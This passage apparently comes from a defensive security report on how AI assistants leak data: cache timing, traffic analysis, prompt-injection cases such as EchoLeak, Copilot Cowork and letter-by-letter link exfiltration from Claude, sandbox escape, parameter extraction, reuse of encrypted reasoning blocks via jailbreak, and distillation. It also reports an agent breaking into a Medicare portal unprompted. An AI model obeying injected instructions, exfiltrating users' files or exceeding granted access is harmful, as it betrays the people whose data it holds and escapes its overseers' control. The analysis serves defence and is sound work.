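A cache attack works best for checking a guess. Gu and colleagues found that detection was fairly reliable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance for very short ones. A forty-page report is easily long enough, so someone who already had a copy could test whether an agency had recently submitted it. But the match has to start at the beginning of the prompt, so they would also need the exact wording of any instructions that the agency's application places before the report.

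Recovering an unknown report is much harder. In theory, an attacker could guess the next token, check whether the reply was faster, and repeat. Gu and colleagues could not do this on commercial services because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token. Each guess also enters the cache, so a later fast reply may only be due to the attacker's own earlier guess. Forms and templates are more exposed, since the attacker may know everything except a name or a diagnosis.

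Addagada cites earlier attacks that recovered prompts with success rates of up to 100% from unprotected installations of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. Gu and colleagues note that one such demonstration ran without network delays and took more than 200 measurements per token. An agency that runs these programs for several departments should still give each department a separate cache, because an insider on the same network would face much less delay than an outside customer.

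Separate caches for each user stop this kind of leak between users, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that the provider then loses the computing savings from prompt openings that users share. Gu and colleagues expect this loss to be small, because strangers rarely send the same long text. It could be larger for an application that puts the same long instructions before every user's question. Addagada proposes sharing the cache for those instructions and separating it where the prompts begin to differ. In a simulation, this kept an estimated 93% of the savings and left no timing signal between users. A provider could also delay fast replies to match slow ones, which still saves computing but doesn't give customers faster replies.

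Outside customers cannot probe a cache that only an organisation's staff share, but staff can still use it to get around need-to-know rules. For example, an analyst on the fraud team could test whether the terrorism team had submitted a particular document. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies set up separate organisations with the provider for groups of staff who should not see each other's information.

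### What an intelligence service could learn

A foreign intelligence service that can watch an agency's internet connection would see which AI provider the agency uses, when staff use it and roughly how much text they exchange. A sudden rise in traffic late at night could be informative even without a classifier.

The earlier base-rate example is less reassuring for an agency than for the general public. Suppose the agency sends 500 prompts a day and 25 of them concern a particular country. A classifier that catches half of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 13 flags a day, and about 96% of them would be correct. In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate was the same, but only about one flag in 21 was correct because the topic's frequency was one in 10,000. The service may already know that the agency works on that country, but a rise from 13 flags a day to 30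 would suggest that something had changed, even if the service couldn't tell which flags were correct.

Training such a classifier could be difficult. The service can easily collect samples from a public chatbot, but it may have no access to an agency's private application, which adds its own instructions and documents to each prompt. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on agents organised in one way and tested it on agents organised in another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) says that traffic analysis needs a separate trained model for each provider and does not identify the individual user. If all the agency's staff connect through one gateway, the service may learn what the agency is working on but not who is doing the work.

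The agency can reduce the leak by turning off streaming, which Microsoft recommends for users concerned about privacy. The whole answer then arrives at once, so an observer can no longer see the pattern of individual tokens, but the user has to wait for the full text. The small models in Pouryousef and colleagues' tests typically sent a piece of text every 19 to 52 milliseconds. At that speed, a 400-token summary would take about 8 to 21 seconds to appear.

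The total size and time would still reveal the length of the answer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that length alone can reveal private information. McDonald and Bar Or give the example of a translation, whose length can hint at the language. The application could pad every answer to one of a few standard sizes and release it after a fixed delay. For an agent, it would also have to hide the number and order of the calls, which could mean sending fake calls and paying for them.

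## Hidden instructions that make assistants and agents send data out

An outsider can also get an agency's AI model to hand over documents by putting instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read when someone at the agency asks it a question. If the model follows the instructions, it uses its access to find the documents and send them out. This is an example of prompt injection.

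In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's refusals, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party deceives the model and the user is the victim, who may never see the text responsible. Refusal training helps less against injection because an injected request can look harmless, such as a request to gather some project files and include a link. Some writers use the terms differently. For example, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) counts a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as a prompt injection.

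### Instructions and data in one stream

An application joins the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and any retrieved text into a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give more weight to instructions from the operator and the analyst than to those in a retrieved document. But the software doesn't enforce this ranking. The model calculates each new token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in a stranger's email can affect the answer in the same way as a sentence from the analyst.

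Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a form that asked for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data, and Reddy and Gujral point out that ordinary language has no fixed format that software could check instead.

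Requiring the model to ignore every instruction in a document would also make it less useful. The analyst may want it to fill in a form according to the form's guidance notes, or to do what a colleague asks in an email. The model has to infer which instructions the analyst wants it to follow, and an attacker can write malicious instructions that look like those.

### The three conditions for theft

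The programmer Simon Willison argues that an attacker can use hidden instructions to steal data only when a model has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that searches restricted reports, summarises outside email and opens web pages meets all three conditions, although each ability is useful and fairly safe alone.

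An assistant's ability to send data out is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a feature for sending messages. To display an image from the web, an application requests it from an address, which can include extra text. If a model writes an image address containing a sentence from a restricted report, the application sends that sentence to the owner of the address when it tries to load the image.

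### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office applications, and it can read any email or file that the employee using it can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this access by sending the employee one email.

When the employee later asked a question, Copilot's retrieval system could copy the outsider's email into the prompt alongside internal documents. The email's instructions led Copilot to put sensitive details from those documents into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's application tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker.

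Microsoft had three safeguards that should have stopped this. A classifier for detecting injected instructions missed the email because the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter that removes outside links from answers missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch pages from anywhere. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no sign of where the instructions had come from.

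The attacker could have obtained any internal file or message that Copilot retrieved for the employee. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers, and reported no known use of it against them. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content.

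Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The attack worked on a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it. Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack found in February 2024 in which an email led Copilot to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

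### Microsoft Copilot Cowork

Microsoft 365 also includes an agent called Copilot Cowork, which can send messages and work with files using the employee's permissions. In May 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make the agent leak those files. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which the instructions were in a "skill", a file that tells the agent how to do a particular task. Only five of the skill's 81 lines were malicious. People often download skills written by strangers.

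The test user asked the agent to review the week's work. The agent followed the skill and obtained download links that would open the user's documents for anyone who had them. It put these links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams tried to load the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server.

Cowork normally asks for permission before it sends an email or a Teams message. It did not ask here because the message was going to the user, and Microsoft had treated such messages as safe. The activity log showed that the agent had sent a message but not what the message contained.

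In the test, the attacker obtained files with financial and personal information, and a real attacker could have taken many of the other files the employee could open. The attack worked in all five trials. Five trials are too few to establish a precise success rate, but a true rate of 55% would produce five successes in a row only about 5% of the time. When PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, instead of letting Cowork choose between models, the agent searched more thoroughly and gave away more documents.

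PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of risk, so it has an interest in publicising it, but its account is detailed enough for others to check. It considers the problem a risk of the product's design rather than a single bug, and it reports no victims by name and no change by Microsoft to this route. Administrators can block downloads from specific sites or of files with a specific sensitivity label. Staff then can't print those files or open them in the Office applications, which is a serious drawback for documents they use every day.

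Microsoft did fix a separate flaw in Cowork, described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. The agent runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no access to outside servers. A malicious script in a skill could get around this restriction through a service that copies files in and out of the sandbox. The attacker could then read email, files and chat history, even after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

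### Claude's web browsing

In the third case, the private data was what Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, remembered about its users from past conversations. Claude also has a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic had limited this tool so that a hostile page could not simply tell Claude to open an address containing the user's secrets. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened (Willison, 2026).

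Ayush Paul used that exception in July 2026. He built a site that supposedly needed the user's name and had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the name by opening the links in order, and Paul's server recorded each one. An eight-letter name took about eight page requests. Paul had written all the addresses in advance, so Claude never had to create one. The site showed these pages only to Claude, and according to Hackaday, a human visitor would have seen a normal page.

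Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Neither account reports that anyone used the method against real victims. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and the company stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opens. This change blocked the method but also makes Claude less useful for research that involves following links between pages.

Anthropic disclosed the exception in its documentation for the version of the tool it offers to programmers, which Willison quoted in September 2025. The documentation listed links from previously opened pages among the permitted addresses and warned of a "residual risk".

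### How much the lack of known victims proves

None of these attacks has a known victim, but a victim might not have noticed. In EchoLeak, the assistant's answer concealed the email, and Cowork's activity log omitted the contents of the message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden instructions made the agent search a user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Because the request left from OpenAI's servers, the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own network or computers. Often, only the company that runs an assistant has records that would show an attack.

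### Training models to resist

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and this clearly helps. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the 13 models resisted every attack. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may have different rates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan has held similar competitions repeatedly through 2026, with scenarios that include data theft and unwanted payments.

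An attacker can try more than once, so a 0.5% success rate is less safe than it sounds. The formula for repeated extraction attempts also applies here. If each attempt independently succeeds 0.5% of the time, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. Trying all 500 inboxes at an agency with 500 staff raises that chance to 92%. At a success rate of 8.5%, ten attempts have a 59% chance.

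Real attempts are not independent, because employees' assistants use the same model. An email that fails against one assistant will probably fail against the others, so sending 500 identical emails is less effective than the formula suggests. But a successful email will probably work against many assistants. Some strategies in the competition worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and against several families of models. An attacker can also buy the same product, practise on their own account until an attack works reliably, and only then send it to the agency. The attack's success rate against the agency would then be closer to the five successes in five trials at Cowork than to the competition's average, which includes every participant's failed attempts.

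A model may identify an attack in its reasoning and still follow the injected instructions. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an attack in which Claude Opus 4.7 did this. Attackers can also disguise their requests. Willison describes an attack on the coding tool Cursor in which a support ticket asked the model to find an "apple" in the project's files, because models often refuse a plain request to steal a login token.

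The Economist has suggested that AI developers should work like Victorian engineers, who could not trust their iron and so built bridges much stronger than necessary. Willison objects that "99% is a failing grade" in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. His objection seems right, because extra beams make a collapse less likely when weak spots in the iron are random, but an attacker deliberately looks for an input that gets past every safeguard.

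### Filtering what goes in and out

An input filter searches incoming text for injected instructions and removes or blocks any it finds before the model reads them. It catches crude attacks, such as an email that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter because it was worded like normal business correspondence, and a filter that blocked such wording would also block real correspondence. Attackers can also encode the instructions to look like meaningless characters. The ticket in the Cursor attack contained instructions encoded this way, and the model decoded them itself.

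A filter that performs well in a test may perform much worse against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to a specific defence, bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A developer who tests a filter only on old attacks therefore doesn't learn how well it resists attacks designed to defeat it.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

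The application can put labels around outside text and tell the model to treat anything inside them as information only. Reddy and Gujral recommend this as part of what they call prompt partitioning. It takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but the labels are tokens in the same stream as the outside text, and they work only if the model follows the instruction. Labeling therefore has the same weakness as training and may fail on a small share of attempts.

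Keeping outside text away from internal documents altogether is more reliable. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. An agency that turned on such an option could still ask Copilot about its own reports, but the answers would leave out anything a supplier or another government had emailed.

A less drastic design uses two models. One reads the outside email but has no tools and no access to other documents. It can return only an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no, and ordinary software checks the format before passing it on. The other model can search the agency's files but never receives the email. If the analyst asks when a supplier can meet, a hidden instruction can at worst produce the wrong date. The design doesn't work as well for summaries, which are free text and could carry the attacker's instructions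 to the second model.

### Removing one of the three conditions

Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions completely. An agent without access to private data has none to leak, and one that reads only trusted text receives no hostile instructions. An agent that can't send data out may still follow hostile instructions, but the attacker receives no data.

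Removing untrusted text is difficult. When researchers reported the support-ticket attack, Cursor advised users to connect its tool only to sources with trusted content, but a support desk has to accept messages from strangers. Untrusted text also arrives in places users don't think of, such as the skill in PromptArmor's test, which the user had installed as a set of instructions to follow.

Limiting the private data an agent can open reduces how much hidden instructions can make it leak. The limit has to apply to every tool the agent can use. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its agent from opening certain protected files directly, but in PromptArmor's test the agent read one of them through the command line.

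Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest condition to remove. Many products try to remove it by allowing data to go only to approved addresses, but he has collected several cases in which an attacker could receive data at an approved address. The cases below include EchoLeak.

| Product and date of disclosure | Approved address | How an attacker could receive data there |
|---|---|---|
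| Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | A Teams service | It fetched any outside address on request |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A web domain whose registration had lapsed | Researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A public site for inspecting web requests | Anyone can create a page there and read what arrives |
| Superhuman email assistant, January 2026 | Google Docs | Google Forms, at the same address, stores submitted text |
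| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own API | The agent could upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account |

In each case, someone had approved an address because they trusted its owner, without checking whether a stranger could collect data there. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites. Superhuman also issued a fix. Google listed this kind of data theft in Antigravity as a known issue it was working on.

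To remove this condition, an agency has to check both the agent and every program that displays its output. Copilot Cowork's files leaked when Teams displayed a message, after the agent had finished its work. Asking the analyst to approve each outgoing message helps only if the screen shows the message's full contents, including image URLs. It doesn't help with a scheduled task that runs overnight, and PromptArmor warns that such a task can repeat the theft every time it runs.

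For restricted reports, the safest arrangement that still lets the analyst do research is probably to use two separate agents, one that can browse the web and read outside email but can't open the reports, and another that can open the reports but can't load anything from outside or send messages. The analyst can copy text from the web agent to the report agent, because the report agent couldn't send a report out even if that text contained hostile instructions. Copying in the other direction would give restricted text to an agent that can send it anywhere. Hostile instructions in text copied from a web page could still make the report agent produce a misleading summary, so the analyst should check any conclusion that depends on outside material.

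### Agents that exceed their authority without being deceived

An agent can also take data without authorisation when no hostile text has told it to. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health system, and took non-public data from there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. OpenAI documented the incident in August but did not notify the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report such behaviour immediately.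 Neither account mentions injected instructions, so a filter for hostile text would not have stopped the agent. Limiting which outside systems the agent could contact might have prevented the break-in, and would also make it harder for a deceived agent to send data out.

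## Extracting a model's parameters, reasoning and behaviour through its interface

An ordinary customer may be able to calculate some of a commercial model's exact parameters, read text that the provider hides, or train an imitation of the model, all without stealing its weights. An imitation is probably the most useful of these to an adversary of a defence agency, and the hardest for a developer to prevent.

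### Exact parameters

Before picking a token, a model condenses the prompt into a hidden vector of d numbers. It multiplies this vector by a final matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits. The number d, the model's width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 logits.

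*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider can use this imbalance to find d and a disguised copy of the final matrix. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and d = 2. The outsider sends three prompts and sees the logits in the last three columns below, but not the matrix or the hidden vectors.

| Token | Row of the final matrix | Prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, hidden vector (2, −1) |
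|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, the logit for prompt C equals the logit for B minus the logit for A. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit this pattern. Only two numbers determine each column, so the column for any further prompt would also be a combination of columns A and B. The columns therefore have rank 2. An outsider can find d by collecting columns until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counting the independent columns.

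Side by side, columns A and B equal the final matrix multiplied by a two-by-two matrix made from the hidden vectors. The outsider doesn't know those vectors, so they recover the final matrix only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

Computers round their results, so in a real model the extra columns are only approximately combinations of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues used a standard calculation to measure how much each additional direction contributes, and looked for where that contribution suddenly drops. They tested six open models, and for five of them the estimated width was within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

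Commercial APIs did not return every logit. OpenAI's API gave scores for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called logit bias. The researchers could raise different tokens in turn to bring any score they needed into the top five. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
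|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. For models where the table gives an estimate, the researchers did not recover the final matrix, to protect the weights.

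OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers notified them. Providers can stop customers from using logit bias and seeing scores in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. They can also remove logit bias, add noise to the scores, or add false dimensions to the final matrix so that the model looks wider than it is.

Some of these restrictions slow the attack without preventing it. Carlini and colleagues could still work out logits without any scores, by adjusting the bias until a different token ranked highest. This took 3.7 queries per logit, whereas their best attack with scores learned four logits per query. They expected that other settings, such as those controlling how randomly the model picks tokens, might also leak logits. They saw no obvious way to extract more than the final matrix, because the calculations in earlier layers don't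 have the same simple form. That matrix holds about 131 million of LLaMA 7B's 7 billion parameters, or 2%, and about 0.4% of the parameters in the 65-billion-parameter version.

For a defence agency, this is a minor loss. An adversary who knows the width can estimate the model's size, and might notice a change in the final matrix after further training, but still can't run the model. An agency that hosts its own model can withhold scores from users who don't need them, which also makes membership inference harder.

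### System prompts

A model can usually repeat its operator's standing instructions if a user gets past its refusals. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) found that a secret in those instructions can leak even if the model never writes it in an answer. He put one secret byte into a model's instructions and told the model not to reveal it. He then asked it to do a short calculation if a particular bit of the byte was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the model used more tokens and took longer when the bit was 1.

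Green repeated the request ten times for each of a letter's eight bits. At 80 requests per letter, an attacker would need about 1,000 requests to recover a 12-character password and 160,000 to recover a 2,000-character system prompt. The method is therefore a greater threat to a short secret than to a long set of instructions.

He also tried to recover the developers' system prompts from Claude and GPT through their APIs. He concluded that neither model has one when accessed through the API, but both produced plausible but fabricated prompts when he pressed them. Someone who claims to have extracted a system prompt should therefore at least show that the same wording comes back in separate conversations, and preferably that the model follows its instructions.

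A defence agency's system prompt might list the places or code words that a model should flag, and anyone who read it would learn what the agency is looking for. The agency should assume that anyone who can use the application can eventually read the prompt, so it should not contain passwords or keys.

### Reasoning traces in encrypted blocks

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers only a summary of it, or nothing. They have a commercial reason to hide the full text, since a competitor could train a model on it. The trace may also contain dangerous information that the model correctly left out of its answer.

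A model may need its earlier reasoning later in the conversation, for example when an agent returns with search results. These three providers send the customer's application an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace, and the application sends this block back with the next request. This saves the provider storage and lets it continue the conversation without retaining the text. The encryption is meant to stop the customer from reading the block, and the server rejects any block that someone has altered.

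*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that, in early July 2026, a customer could take a block from one session and use it in another. The block could even come from another customer's session, apparently because each provider encrypted all customers' blocks with a single key.

Blocks also worked across models from the same provider. Every Gemini model tested could read every other Gemini model's blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier OpenAI models. The Claude models could read one another's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's blocks.

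This let a weak model reveal a strong model's reasoning. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.8 to refuse requests for its reasoning trace, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, had weaker defences. The researchers asked Opus an ordinary question and put the encrypted block it returned into a request to Haiku. Anthropic's server decrypted the block and gave it to Haiku as though it were Haiku's own earlier reasoning. A simple jailbreak then got Haiku to copy it out. The researchers didn't have to break the encryption or send Opus a request it would have refused.

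One fixed jailbreak was enough for Haiku, but GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's weakest suitable model, required different requests and repeated attempts. The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 long traces with Haiku would have cost about $720.

#### Checking the recovered text

Haiku might have invented a plausible trace instead of copying the real one. The researchers had no original traces for comparison, but providers report the number of reasoning tokens for billing. For 120 programming problems from the website Codeforces, the researchers sent each recovered trace as ordinary input to the model that had produced it. For most problems, the provider's token count for this input was close to the number of reasoning tokens originally billed.

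A matching count makes it unlikely that Haiku summarised the trace, but a paraphrase of the same length would also match. Panfilov and colleagues accept that they can't verify every token. Some of the secrets they recovered from other people's sessions provide better evidence.

#### Secrets in public logs

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 published agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face that still contained encrypted blocks, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They report finding 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. The material from genuine users included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens. Only 0.3% of blocks contained a leak, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one real sensitive item.

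These counts are approximate because another model labelled items as sensitive and some sessions came from benchmarks that use invented people. The paper also gives totals of 912 items with benchmarks included and 704 from genuine sessions alone, but doesn't clearly reconcile them with the headline figures.

Of those 704 items, 640 appeared at least partly in the visible conversation and 64 did not appear there at all. The decoding model had received only the block and could hardly have guessed a random key, so the 640 matches are strong evidence that it was reading real text. The other 64 are more worrying for privacy but harder to check. The researchers suggest that they came from the model's memory of earlier sessions, or that users had deleted them from the visible text before publishing. The decoding model may also have made up a few of the names.

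Attempts to clean up logs repeatedly caused leaks. If an analyst asks an agent to remove an informant's name from a session before sharing it with a contractor, the model may list the name in its hidden reasoning as something to remove. The name is then gone from the visible log but remains in the block of hidden reasoning. The analyst can't search or edit that block, so the only safe course is to delete it.

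A block can also carry instructions into an agency. In one test, the researchers had o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, reason about an instruction to back up every presentation to an outside server. They gave the resulting block to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the file. An input filter can't detect this kind of prompt injection because it can't read the block, so an agency should be wary of continuing an agent session that a stranger has published.

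The recovered traces also cast doubt on the summaries that providers show. For one mathematics problem, the summary described Opus 4.8 working through the geometry, but in the recovered trace the model stated the correct answer before it tried to solve the problem. A defence agency that files these summaries to document how a model reached an assessment may be keeping a misleading record.

#### Green's warning and the fixes

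Green had reported in May 2026 that blocks worked across sessions and accounts. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number reappeared when he used the block in another account. However, he couldn't get models to reveal text he had told them to withhold. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce his results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, and the later attack showed that he was right.

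Panfilov and colleagues notified the providers before publishing, and by August their attack no longer worked. They recommend that providers write the customer's identity into the protected part of each block, so the server can reject a block sent by anyone else. Tying a block to one conversation is harder, because customers have good reasons to copy a conversation, shorten it or continue it with a cheaper model. Providers could also keep the traces on their own servers, but that would conflict with a promise not to retain customers' text.

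These measures don't protect blocks that are already public unless the provider also retires the old keys and refuses to decrypt anything made with them. The paper does not specify which changes each provider made, so an agency that has shared old logs should remove the blocks where it can and replace any password or key that those sessions handled. Better encryption can't fully protect the reasoning either, because the model has to read it, and a user who gets past the model's refusals may still obtain the text.

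### Imitation by distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Whoever is training the student sends the teacher thousands of prompts that exercise a chosen ability, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student to answer in the same way. The student has its own weights and may have a different design. It usually resembles the teacher most on the kinds of prompts used in training. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but most forbid customers to distil their models.

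Distillation works better when the student sees the teacher's reasoning, because it can learn the steps as well as the answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment that used GPT-5.4 mini's outputs on 10,000 prompts to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A student trained on the answers alone scored 68.4% on a mathematics test. One that also received reasoning reconstructed from the answers and summaries scored 76.0%, and the teacher's actual reasoning might help more.

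#### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censored versions of political answers | Request data led to specific researchers |
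| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, image analysis and later reasoning traces | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, shared infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the companies got access through resellers with large networks of accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

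A single distillation request can look exactly like ordinary work. Anthropic says it recognises a campaign when coordinated accounts send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. It has built classifiers to find these patterns, tightened identity checks, and begun sharing evidence with other developers. But it can't withhold useful answers from paying customers, so a distiller who sends fewer requests may well escape notice.

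#### Replies and later accusations

CNN asked all three companies for comment (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). None had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, and DeepSeek had not commented publicly on that either.

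In July, the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its model Kimi K3. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to technical innovations in the model.

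Anthropic further alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' prompts to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. This allegation matters more for confidentiality. ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic уличила китайских конкурентов в скрытом использовании Claude* (2026) puts the number at nearly 300,000 Moonshot customer requests in ten days. It also quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who called the US accusations of technology theft unfounded and politically motivated.

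The forwarded prompts exposed sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Inc. Russia describes a prompt from an IT specialist that contained working credentials for the database of a Russian state body linked to the defence ministry, which the specialist was working on. If Anthropic's account is right, the specialist thought they were using a Chinese company's model but had given the credentials to an American company. As with Novita's routing error, the specialist would not have been able to tell from the answers.

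Inc. Russia also reports that both companies allegedly saved some of these conversations and bypassed Anthropic's protection to extract Claude's reasoning from them. It does not specify whether they used the flaw that Panfilov and colleagues found. Anthropic has since tightened its detection and, in Fable 5.1, stopped new API accounts from altering the text before the model's reasoning.

#### What outsiders can verify

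Anthropic's best evidence is in its own account, payment and request records, which outsiders can't inspect, although Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of its findings. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the accused companies compete with it and it uses the allegations to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The claim that people at these companies queried Claude on a large scale seems fairly credible, because a provider can observe such traffic directly. Anthropic's claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much less well supported, because a count of exchanges does not show which answers were used in training or how much they improved a model. DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges is comparatively small but may still matter, since the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B used only 10,000 prompts.

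Outsiders can test whether one model behaves suspiciously like another. Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi K3 the first 1% of Opus 4.8's recovered reasoning on 30 exam questions and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the whole visible answer. They measured how many short phrases from the start of Opus's answer also appeared in Kimi's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap rose from 0.160 to 0.305 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.203 to 0.289 on the others. Another open model, Inkling, hardly changed, and Kimi did not change significantly when it received the start of Inkling's reasoning instead.

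Panfilov and colleagues call their findings "suggestive but inconclusive". Kimi could have learned Claude's style from Claude's answers on public web pages rather than from answers Moonshot collected through fraudulent accounts. The sample was also small, and the researchers could not confirm that the recovered reasoning was exact. The tested model came out months after the February accusations, so the test can't settle them.

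### Rehearsing attacks on a copy

An adversary could use an imitation of a defence agency's model to practise attacks. It could try thousands of inputs on its own computers without a provider noticing or closing its account. It would also have the copy's weights, which allow more powerful searches for inputs that make the model fail. If the agency used its model to summarise foreign news, the adversary could rewrite a false story until the copy's summary repeated the main claim and left out the reasons for doubt, then publish that version.

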